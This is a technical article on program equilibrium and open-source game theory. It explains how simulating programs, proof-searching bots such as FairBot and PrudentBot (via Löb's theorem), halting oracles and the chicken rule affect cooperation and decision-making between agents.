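This doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each player's payoff there is the sum of an amount that depends on their own move and an amount that depends on the other player's, so only the average cooperation rates matter. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games of this kind, as long as the plan doesn't require coordinated random choices. The theorem covers the game in which the third player has to know whom to punish. Each player now simulates everyone and can see who defected first, and full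 cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

In other games, a player can profit by deviating with a fairly low probability. In one such game, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If sent, the money doubles, and the second player can keep all $6 or return $4. The players would like the first to send the money and the second to return $4, which leaves the first player with $4 and the second with $2.

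Suppose the second player's program keeps everything with probability q. It can base this choice on a random number that stays in the list at every simulated round, so it keeps everything in all of the simulated rounds or in none. The first player's program therefore detects this with probability at most q, and sends the money with probability at least 1 − q. The second player averages at least (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. With q = 1/4, this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning the money.

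In games with more than two players, the punishers may also fail to act together. In another example, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can defect and take 14, which leaves any cooperators with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

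If the pirates share a random list, the threat of two lawyers can keep them all cooperating. Suppose instead that they have no shared list and the first pirate defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

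### Other ways to simulate

All the programs so far use the same simulation scheme, but other schemes can do better in some games. In the game with the $3, the second player could submit a program that always returns $4 without simulating anything. The first player's program could then run it twice with separate random numbers and send the money only if it returned $4 both times. A second player whose program kept everything with probability q would average at most (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than $2. The programs halt because only one of them simulates the other.

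Cooper and colleagues call a program "simulationist" if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against programs that the players submitted or that are themselves simulationist. Without the second condition, a program could learn about its opponent's text indirectly. For example, it could run εGroundedFairBot against a program that checks its opponent's text for extra spaces. εGroundedFairBot would usually run that program on εGroundedFairBot's own text and copy the result, which would reveal whether the text had extra spaces.

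Even simulationist programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, given a mild condition on halting. A program's depth in a given run is the length of its longest chain of simulations, which depends on its random numbers. A simulation always has a smaller depth than the run that started it, so a program can detect a defection in a run of depth 10 only when its own depth is at least 11.

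Suppose 10 is the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and the first pirate defects whenever it gets that far. For the lawyers to deter this, the second pirate's program must reach depth 11 at least three-quarters of the time. But then the second pirate could defect at depth 11, and to deter that, the first pirate's program would have to reach depth 12 at least three-quarters of the time. This contradicts the assumption that 10 is the greatest depth it reaches that often, and the same argument works for any other number.

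Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain without shared randomness. They sketch a program that takes several independent samples of each player's move in the early rounds and lets the distribution of depth differ between players. They haven't proved how much this program achieves, and the question is open even for two players.

### Watching the same simulation

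The players could avoid conflicting histories by watching one simulation together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates the players in the same situation and shows both of them the result before they move.

A single simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated players have no simulation device of their own, a player who sees a simulation knows that they are real and that nobody will respond to their move. Both real players therefore defect, even if the simulated players cooperated.

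In the recursive version, the simulated players also have a device, and so do the players in their simulation. Each time, the device has a small chance ε, say 1%, of refusing to simulate, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost players move without seeing anything, the players one level up see their moves and then choose, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' moves determine payoffs, and the simulated players care only about those payoffs.

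Suppose both players use grim trigger, cooperating unless some simulation showed a defection. A player who has seen only cooperation has a chance ε of being real, in which case defecting would bring 3. If the player is simulated, the players one level up would see the defection and defect too, and so on up to the real players, who would each get 1. Defecting is therefore worth 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average, while cooperating is worth 2, so cooperation is at least as good whenever ε is at most 1/2. With a 1% chance of refusal, defecting is worth 1.02 and cooperating is worth 2.

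In the ordinary program game, a player who simulated the opponent and then made the best reply ended up defecting. Here, the best reply is to cooperate, because the player's own move will probably appear in someone else's simulation. The results the player has already seen are fixed, as the predictor's verdict was in "agent simulates predictor", but defecting inside a simulation causes the players at the levels above to defect. A causal decision theorist would therefore cooperate too. Kovarik and colleagues point out that superrational cooperation generally depends on a controversial answer to Newcomb's problem, but that this mechanism doesn't.

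The device makes the one-shot game equivalent to a repeated game. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Only the last round counts, but the players don't know which round is the last. Round k is the last with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ε, which is also round k's weight in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts 1 − ε times as much as the one before. Any pair of strategies therefore gives the same expected payoffs in both games.

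The folk theorem for repeated games also applies here, including its unfair equilibria. For example, one player could insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations below them was divisible by 10, and enforce this with grim trigger. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because players must agree to use it and would agree only if they all expected to gain. Cooper and colleagues' programs with a shared list can be seen as a version of the device that needs no central operator.

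The equivalence also holds from the point of view of a player inside the game. For a player who has seen m simulations, the chance that there are exactly n levels above is (1 − ε)ⁿε, whatever m is. This is also the chance that a repeated game will last exactly n more rounds. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when people can't tell different moments in their lives apart. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for instance, a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and remembers no earlier waking. Most of the rival methods agree here, because players know how many simulations they have seen by the time they move, and this number is different at every level.

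A fixed limit on the number of simulations would remove the reason to cooperate. Suppose the device runs at most three simulations, one inside another, and starts each with probability 0.8. The real players see all three about 51% of the time. Players who see three know they are real, so they defect. Players who see two can work out that anyone simulating them will defect regardless of what the simulation shows, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to players who see one or none.

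The players must also have no other way to tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which this seems achievable. Alice and Bob each authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for them, and each gives her a program that reads the results of the nested simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the programs on her own computer and donates the amounts that the outermost pair outputs. The programs receive no other information, so they can't tell which pair is real unless her computer has a security flaw. If the programs instead had to make the donations themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build a convincing copy of the banks' systems.

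## How can proof take the place of simulation?

Random halting keeps simulations finite, but εGroundedFairBot still has to run its opponent to predict the opponent's move. A program can instead search for a mathematical proof about that move. Two programs that do this can cooperate without running each other.

### Statements about programs as statements about numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a formal system with axioms about adding and multiplying natural numbers, plus a principle of induction. It can express claims about programs because a program's text, its input and every step of its run are finite strings of symbols, which a fixed code can turn into numbers. "Program p outputs C on reading q" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a complete run of p on q ending in C. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*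 that this works for any programming language, so the players could write their programs in different ones.

A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof line by line, and can search for one by checking every string of symbols in turn.

If p outputs C on reading q, PA can prove it, because the record of the run supplies a proof. PA can also prove what a program outputs without tracing a run. For example, a few lines about DefectBot's code are enough to prove that it outputs D on every input.

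Proofs are finite strings, so PA can also express statements about what PA proves. Logicians write PA ⊢ φ when PA proves the statement φ, and □φ for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that PA ⊢ φ is something we assert about PA from outside, while □φ is a sentence that can appear in PA's own proofs.

### The easy case

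The easiest program of this kind to analyse looks for a proof of a conditional statement. Critch and colleagues call it CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation".

```
CIMCIC(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "if I output C, the opponent outputs C": output C
    otherwise: output D
```

When CIMCIC faces an exact copy, both halves of the conditional are the same statement. PA proves "if X, then X" for any X, so the proof search succeeds and both copies cooperate. Neither copy has to determine beforehand whether X is true.

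Suppose that the opponent is a reworded CIMCIC, with an extra space or with its two branches swapped. The two halves of the conditional are then about different texts. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that the conditional is still relatively easy to prove, because the rewording makes no difference to what the program outputs. This is the right idea, but to complete the argument we must also prove in PA that both programs' searches succeed, since each is now looking for a proof of a slightly different statement. Löb's theorem, which also explains the harder case below, lets us do this.

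CIMCIC is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. CIMCIC cooperates only if it finds a proof of the conditional "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates." The conditional is then true, and since CIMCIC cooperates, so does its opponent. Against DefectBot, the search must fail, because a proof would make CIMCIC cooperate and so make the conditional false. CIMCIC therefore defects, which makes the conditional true because its first half is false, even though PA has no proof of it.

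### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, with no "if" attached:

```
FairBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent outputs C on reading my text": output C
    otherwise: output D
```

The search covers proofs of any length, so an ordinary program could never establish that the search had failed. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore describe such agents as consulting an oracle that reports whether a proof exists. DupocBot is an ordinary program because it limits the length of the proofs it searches for.

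FairBot clearly cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But when two FairBots play each other, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do if they could only search for proofs up to a fixed length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the programs would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

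In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ. So PA can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it proves anyway. This may surprise anyone who trusts PA, since □φ → φ means only that PA is right about φ. For example, let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine presents as a special case of Löb's.

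For two identical FairBots, the argument is short:

1. Let φ be the statement "FairBot outputs C on reading FairBot's text."
2. By its code, FairBot outputs C in this match if PA proves φ. PA can verify this from the code, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.
4. The search therefore succeeds, and both FairBots output C.

Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two programs are the same, and give a second proof that doesn't require them to be. Suppose Row and Column write their FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's.

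1. From Row's code, PA ⊢ (□B → A). From Column's code, PA ⊢ (□A → B).
2. Anything that proves "A and B" also proves A and proves B. PA can verify this too, so PA ⊢ (□(A and B) → (□A and □B)).
3. Putting these together, PA ⊢ (□(A and B) → (A and B)).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ (A and B), so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The same argument completes the case of the reworded CIMCIC. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", the two conditionals that the programs try to prove. Both programs then cooperate, so step 3 holds for them too.

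Spaces, reordered conditions and the choice of programming language therefore no longer matter. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard wrote CliqueBot in BASIC while McAfee specified it in the language of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other, whereas FairBots written in those two languages would cooperate. FairBots don't even need to use the same formal system. One could search for proofs in PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the assumption that PA is inconsistent. Both systems prove everything PA proves, so each search finds the proof that exists in PA.

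### Why the circle closes

MimicBot loops because it has to wait for its opponent's run to finish. FairBot instead looks for a proof, which is a finite string that passes a mechanical check. Whether such a proof exists doesn't depend on which program looks for it first, so FairBot doesn't have to wait for its opponent's search.

It may still seem that any such proof would be infinitely long, because it would have to show that Row's program proves that Column's program proves that Row's program proves something, and so on. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this chain with a sentence that refers to itself. Let φ be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose that PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). The diagonal lemma, the counterpart of quining for logical formulas, provides a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". PA can then reason as follows:

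1. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then PA proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ", because this is what ψ amounts to.
2. PA also proves that it proves ψ, since it can check the proof. Combining this with step 1, PA proves φ.
3. We know that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. So if PA proves ψ, then φ is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of ψ.
5. PA therefore proves ψ, and by step 3, φ is true.

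The argument has five steps, none of which relies on the result of either program's search. The only fact it uses about the two programs is that they would cooperate if a proof of cooperation existed, and anyone can see this from their code. Because the argument is itself such a proof, it rules out mutual defection, which would also fit the programs' instructions if there were no proof.

Critch and colleagues suspect that a more intuitive argument exists, one that would begin "This proof is a proof of C" and need no separate sentence ψ. They leave this as an open problem.

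FairBot can't be exploited if PA is sound, because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and the opponent then does cooperate. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 against FairBot. It gets 2 by submitting FairBot too, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot.

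### The same theorem produces defection

Nothing in the argument depends on cooperation being good for the players. FairBot's mirror image searches for a proof of defection instead:

```
MirrorBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent outputs D on reading my text": output D
    otherwise: output C
```

Let φ now be the statement that MirrorBot defects against its copy. It follows from MirrorBot's code that PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), so PA ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem, and both copies defect. Oesterheld told Filan that C and D are only labels here, and that two programs that look for a proof of label A will both output label A.

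Critch and colleagues, who limit the length of the proofs, call this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other and get 1 each, while two FairBots cooperate and get 2 each, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. Filan describes both results as self-fulfilling prophecies, so programmers need to set up the one that leads to cooperation. Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions that are about to open their internal rules to each other. If an institution cooperates only because it hasn't confirmed that the other side will defect, they say it should first change its policy so that it cooperates once it knows that the other side will cooperate.

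When FairBot plays its mirror image, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. The mirror image cooperates only if its search fails. PA can't prove that any unlimited search through its own proofs fails, because if PA were inconsistent, every such search would succeed. FairBot therefore finds no proof of cooperation and defects. FairBot's defection also depends on a failed search, so the mirror image finds no proof of it and cooperates.

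This argument doesn't carry over directly to programs that search only for proofs up to a length limit, because PA can prove that a limited search fails, although the proof may be long. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome but couldn't prove it by symmetry, because the proof checker might treat the letters C and D differently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves it for a system designed to treat them alike. The system's only axiom about the two moves is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, with no indication of which is which. Swapping C and D throughout any proof then gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects. A computer has checked the paper's proof.

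### Modal agents

Working out each match by hand would be slow, and FairBot's unlimited search can't be run on a computer. Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs, called modal agents, for which a finite calculation gives the result of each match. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable. These statements may concern the opponent's move against the agent itself or against any of a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot is a modal agent because it cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot) is true. CliqueBot isn't one, because it responds differently to two programs even when PA can prove that they always act alike.

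The definition allows an agent to use the opponent's moves only inside a □. MimicBot breaks this rule, and its instructions are consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If both agents follow the rule, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that their definitions have exactly one solution.

One way to find the solution is to assign moves in stages, numbered from 0:

- At each stage, count "PA proves X" as true if X was true at every earlier stage.
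- Use the two agents' definitions to work out their moves at that stage.
- Continue until the moves settle. The settled moves are the ones the agents actually make.

No stage comes before stage 0, so everything counts as provable there, as it would if PA were inconsistent. Two FairBots therefore cooperate at stage 0, and they cooperate at every later stage because each has cooperated at all the stages before it. Two copies of FairBot's mirror image defect at stage 0 and continue to defect. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, but DefectBot defects at that stage, so FairBot defects from stage 1 on.

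Provability logicians call this kind of calculation Kripke semantics. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that uses it to compute the result of any match between two modal agents. The program can't carry out the agents' unlimited searches, but it can work out whether they would succeed.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, where defecting would bring 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra unit without losing FairBot's cooperation.

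```
PrudentBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent outputs C on reading my text"
    and PA+1 proves "the opponent outputs D on reading DefectBot's text": output C
    otherwise: output D
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, but an inconsistent PA would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency. PA+1 can use its extra axiom to rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

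Consistency corresponds to leaving out stage 0, so "PA+1 proves X" counts as true if X was true at every earlier stage except stage 0. The table gives the programs' moves at each stage, in the order the programs are named.

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
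| PrudentBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot with PA in both tests, and FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D |

PrudentBot gets 2 against FairBot and against itself, 1 against DefectBot and 3 against CooperateBot. The last row shows the result without the extra axiom. FairBot plays C against DefectBot at stage 0, so "PA proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false from stage 1 onwards. PrudentBot then defects, and FairBot defects soon after.

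PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent has to ask what its opponent does against some program that isn't playing, such as DefectBot, if it is to defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot. Suppose an agent asks only what the opponent does against the agent itself. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the agent gets the same answer about both opponents and has to treat them alike.

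PrudentBot isn't the best program against every modal agent. TrollBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2. Whenever two modal agents differ in how they treat some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

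Other opponents are merely slow to show that they will cooperate. WaitFairBot defects at all the early stages and only then begins to respond to its opponent's later moves. If WaitFairBot waits long enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defecting by then. So no modal agent can both defect against DefectBot and cooperate with every version of WaitFairBot.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

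Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against seeing FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, even though CooperateBot always cooperates and does no harm. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends, which would benefit the virus. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and the virus plays CooperateBot. Few people would feel they owed it to the virus to go out. Many things act in ways that happen to benefit us and won't change whatever we do, and we don't usually repay them.

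Oesterheld agrees that a program shouldn't cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But if a player who knows the subject submitted the opponent, Oesterheld thinks an apparent CooperateBot may be part of a larger plan. That player might choose at random from a family of programs:

- Program 0 is CooperateBot.
- Program 1 cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with program 0.
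- Program 2 cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with program 1, and so on.

Suppose there are ten such programs, numbered 0 to 9 and equally likely. FairBot cooperates with program 0, so program 1 cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this and cooperates in return. The same happens with programs 2 to 9, so FairBot averages 2. PrudentBot defects against program 0 and gets 3, but program 1 then defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects too. The same happens with programs 2 to 9, so PrudentBot gets 1 against each of the other nine programs and averages 1.2.

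More generally, defecting against one program in the family gains the player 1 if that program is the actual opponent and loses 2 if the next program is, so it is worthwhile only if the next program is less than half as likely to be the opponent. With ten equally likely programs, the best plan is to defect against program 9, which no other program checks, and cooperate with the rest. The family works much like εGroundedFairBot, except that the player makes the random choice before submitting a program instead of leaving it to the program.

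Whether to exploit CooperateBot depends on where it came from. Filan objects that most things in the world are more like the rock, and that people do submit badly designed programs to tournaments. Oesterheld agrees that a tournament entrant should mostly exploit such programs, and guesses that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful. A program could try to tell whether a strategic player wrote its opponent, but Filan points out that this would make the program more complicated, and so harder for others to prove things about.

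PrudentBot's test is also only a rough way to check what matters, which is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. Filan and Oesterheld consider a program that checks this directly. It would first look for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", and defect if it found one. Otherwise it would behave like FairBot or CIMCIC.

Neither version replaces PrudentBot. If the second step is FairBot's, the program always defects, because any proof that the opponent cooperates is also a proof that the opponent cooperates if the program defects. If the second step is CIMCIC's, the program cooperates with its copy, but only after its first search has failed. PA can't prove that this search fails, so FairBot can't prove that the program cooperates, and therefore defects against it. PrudentBot avoids this problem because it cooperates only when both its searches succeed.

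### Proof meets simulation

One player who wants robust cooperation might submit a program that searches for proofs, while another submits a program that simulates. Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that FairBot, CIMCIC, a modified PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot all cooperate with one another when ε is small enough. Every pair of them also forms a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

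CIMCIC and εGroundedFairBot are the easiest pair to analyze. If CIMCIC cooperates, εGroundedFairBot does too, whichever branch it takes. PA can prove this conditional from the code, and it is the one CIMCIC tries to prove, so both programs cooperate. This argument does not need Löb's theorem.

FairBot needs an unconditional proof that its opponent cooperates. Let φ be the statement that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves φ, FairBot cooperates, and so εGroundedFairBot cooperates too. So PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ, which gives FairBot the proof it needs. The argument is much the same when FairBot meets another FairBot.

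The original PrudentBot would defect against εGroundedFairBot, because εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. εGroundedFairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.95 and defects if θ is 0.96.

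PA has no built-in notion of probability, but these proofs need very little probability theory. As in CorrelatedBot, Oesterheld puts the random numbers in the program's input, here as a list of bits. If ε is 1/16, for example, εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright when its first four bits are all 0. A proof in PA then only has to cover two cases, lists that begin with four 0s and lists that don't.

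### Opponents that nobody can analyse

All these programs are a few lines long, which makes it easy to prove things about them. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but wonders which real programs anyone could prove much about. Critch and colleagues note that if an opponent is made of "spaghetti code" and DupocBot can't verify that it will cooperate, DupocBot won't reward it for cooperating. They count this as an advantage because it gives people a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to check.

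Someone who builds a neural network may not have that choice, since training sets the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a network simply outputs C, the record of its calculation amounts to a proof that it cooperates, though a very long one. If its move depends on what FairBot does, FairBot needs a proof of how the network would respond to cooperation, which the record of a single run doesn't provide. εGroundedFairBot only needs to be able to run the network.

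Filan thinks of the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs that programs might have about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Levine points to logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. A program could use it to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate. But FairBot's cooperation with its copy depends on a theorem about proof, so we would need a separate argument to show that a program that cooperates whenever its estimate is high enough also cooperates with its copy.

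## What does a halting oracle change?

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so if no proof of cooperation exists, an ordinary computer would search forever and never defect. Writers on proof-based players often avoid this by giving the players a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops.

No ordinary program could do the oracle's job, because the halting problem is undecidable. *Modal combat*, an online article about modal agents, concedes that assuming an oracle is unrealistic but defends it as a useful stand-in for superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein accept the assumption because they want to define what choosing the best action means, not to write a practical program.

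### From halting to provability

The oracle answers questions about halting, but it can also settle whether PA proves a given statement φ. Consider this program:

```
ProofSearch(φ):
    for each string of symbols, shortest first:
        if the string is a proof of φ in PA: stop
```

ProofSearch(φ) stops if φ has a proof and runs forever if it doesn't, so a player can query the oracle about whether it stops instead of running it. FairBot does this for the statement "the opponent outputs C on reading my text", then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. Against DefectBot, it now defects after a single query.

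If the oracle returns no, PA has no proof of φ, but φ may still be true. For example, if PA is sound, the statement that PA is consistent is true, but PA proves neither that statement nor its negation, so the oracle returns no for both.

### Questions the oracle can't answer

A player that uses a halting oracle can determine the move of an opponent that doesn't. It writes a program that runs the opponent and halts only if the opponent outputs C, then asks the oracle whether that program halts. The oracle's answers are guaranteed only for programs that don't consult the oracle themselves, so two oracle-using players can't determine each other's moves this way.

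No oracle could correctly answer every halting question about programs that consult it, because a program could ask whether it would itself stop and then do the opposite. A second oracle could answer these questions for programs that use only the first. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a second oracle to the program that represents an agent's surroundings, so that this program can run the agent. But if the players could also use the second oracle, it could not correctly answer every halting question about them. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by randomising in borderline cases.

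FairBot doesn't have this problem, because it queries the oracle only about proofs. ProofSearch checks strings of symbols, so it is an ordinary program even when φ describes two players that call the oracle. Vladimir Slepnev made this point in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011; UDT is updateless decision theory), after a reader doubted that the oracle could answer any questions about programs that call it.

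The oracle changes what PA can prove about the players. If an ordinary program outputs C, PA can prove this from the record of its run. The record of an oracle-using player also contains the oracle's answers. When the oracle answers that a proof exists, PA can confirm this by checking the proof. But PA can't confirm that no proof exists, because it can't prove its own consistency. An oracle-using player can therefore make a move that PA can't prove it makes.

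### Spurious counterfactuals

FairBot's author decided in advance when it should cooperate. An agent could instead work out the best action from the payoffs. Slepnev's earlier post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* models this with two programs, World and Agent. World computes a payoff and runs Agent as part of the calculation. Agent has the source code of both programs. For each action a, it searches for a payoff u for which it can prove "if Agent does a, World returns u", and it then takes the action with the highest u.

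Agent doesn't need to be told which parts of World are copies of it or predictions about it. As Soares and Fallenstein note, a proof about World's output takes these into account wherever they are. In Newcomb's problem, for example, World might look like this:

```
World:
    clear box = 1,000
    opaque box = 1,000,000 if Agent outputs "one box", otherwise 0
    if Agent outputs "one box": return opaque box
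    otherwise: return clear box + opaque box
```

Suppose Agent's search happens to produce proofs of these two statements first:

- If I take one box, I get 0.
- If I take both boxes, I get 1,000.

Agent compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes. The first statement is then true, because Agent doesn't take one box and a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Both of the statements Agent reasoned from were true and had valid proofs, yet it got $1,000 when it could have had $1 million. Nesov uses this case to show that an agent needs to find the right proofs first, in addition to having a correct proof system.

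"If I take one box, I get 0" is a spurious counterfactual, since it is true only because the agent doesn't take one box. Löb's theorem makes it possible for PA to prove such a statement before Agent has decided anything. Suppose Agent has an oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes through each list in order and records the first payoff that PA proves would follow from the action. The list for one box starts with 0, and the list for both boxes starts with 1,000. Let φ be the statement "Agent doesn't take one box."

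1. Suppose PA proves φ. Then PA also proves every statement that begins "if Agent takes one box", including the one that ends "World returns 0".
2. Agent therefore records 0 for one box. It records 1,000 for both boxes, which is first on the list and follows from World's code.
3. Since 1,000 is more than 0, Agent takes both boxes, so φ is true.
4. PA can verify these steps from the code, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.

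Agent does take both boxes, and the oracle hasn't helped. Benson-Tilsen analyzes agents of this kind in general and finds that their choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry in each list.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an even simpler case, where an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. They admit they cheated slightly, since their agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better, and otherwise takes the $10. A more even-handed agent that tried short proofs first would take the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short.

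But trying short proofs first isn't a general solution. Suppose World does a long calculation before it hands over the $10. A spurious proof can then be shorter than a genuine one, because it relies on the agent not taking the $10 and so can skip the calculation. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and acts on it only after checking that it is valid. The other program supplies a valid proof that taking the $5 is best, so the agent takes the $5. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of $10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the better choice by luck.

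### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov's agent, which Slepnev published in 2011, uses an oracle and adds one step before the search for payoffs:

```
Agent:
    1. for each action a:
           if PA proves "Agent doesn't do a": do a at once
    2. for each action a:
           find a payoff u such that PA proves "if Agent does a, World returns u"
           if there is no such payoff: break down without choosing
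    3. do the action with the highest payoff found in step 2
```

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves that Agent doesn't do a, Agent does a. Nesov had stated the rule some months earlier as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If PA is sound, the rule prevents any such proof from existing, because the proof would make Agent do a and PA would have proved something false. The rule therefore never takes effect when PA is sound.

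To show that Agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, Slepnev uses two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "if Agent takes one box, World returns 1,000,000" and "if Agent takes both boxes, World returns 1,000". Both statements follow from World's code, whatever Agent's code is.

Lemma 2: PA doesn't prove any other payoff for either action. Suppose it proves "if Agent takes one box, World returns 42". By Lemma 1, it also proves that World returns 1,000,000 in that case. World can't return both values, so PA proves that Agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule then makes Agent take one box, so PA has proved a falsehood, which is impossible if PA is sound. The same argument works for taking both boxes.

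Step 2 therefore finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so Agent takes one box. One reader pointed out that a program that always took one box would do just as well. But Agent's instructions aren't specific to boxes, so the same agent can also solve other problems.

Slepnev originally wrote that a spurious proof would make the formal system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Consistency alone rules out a spurious proof about the first action that step 1 checks. If PA proved that Agent doesn't do this action, it could also prove that this proof exists and hence that Agent does do it, a contradiction. For the second action, PA would also need to prove that the first check failed, which it can't do. Commenters on the post showed that with two actions it is enough to assume that PA+1, the stronger system PrudentBot uses,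 is consistent.

### Cooperating with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, World runs Agent for both players:

```
World:
    my move = Agent's output
    copy's move = Agent's output
    return my payoff from the table
```

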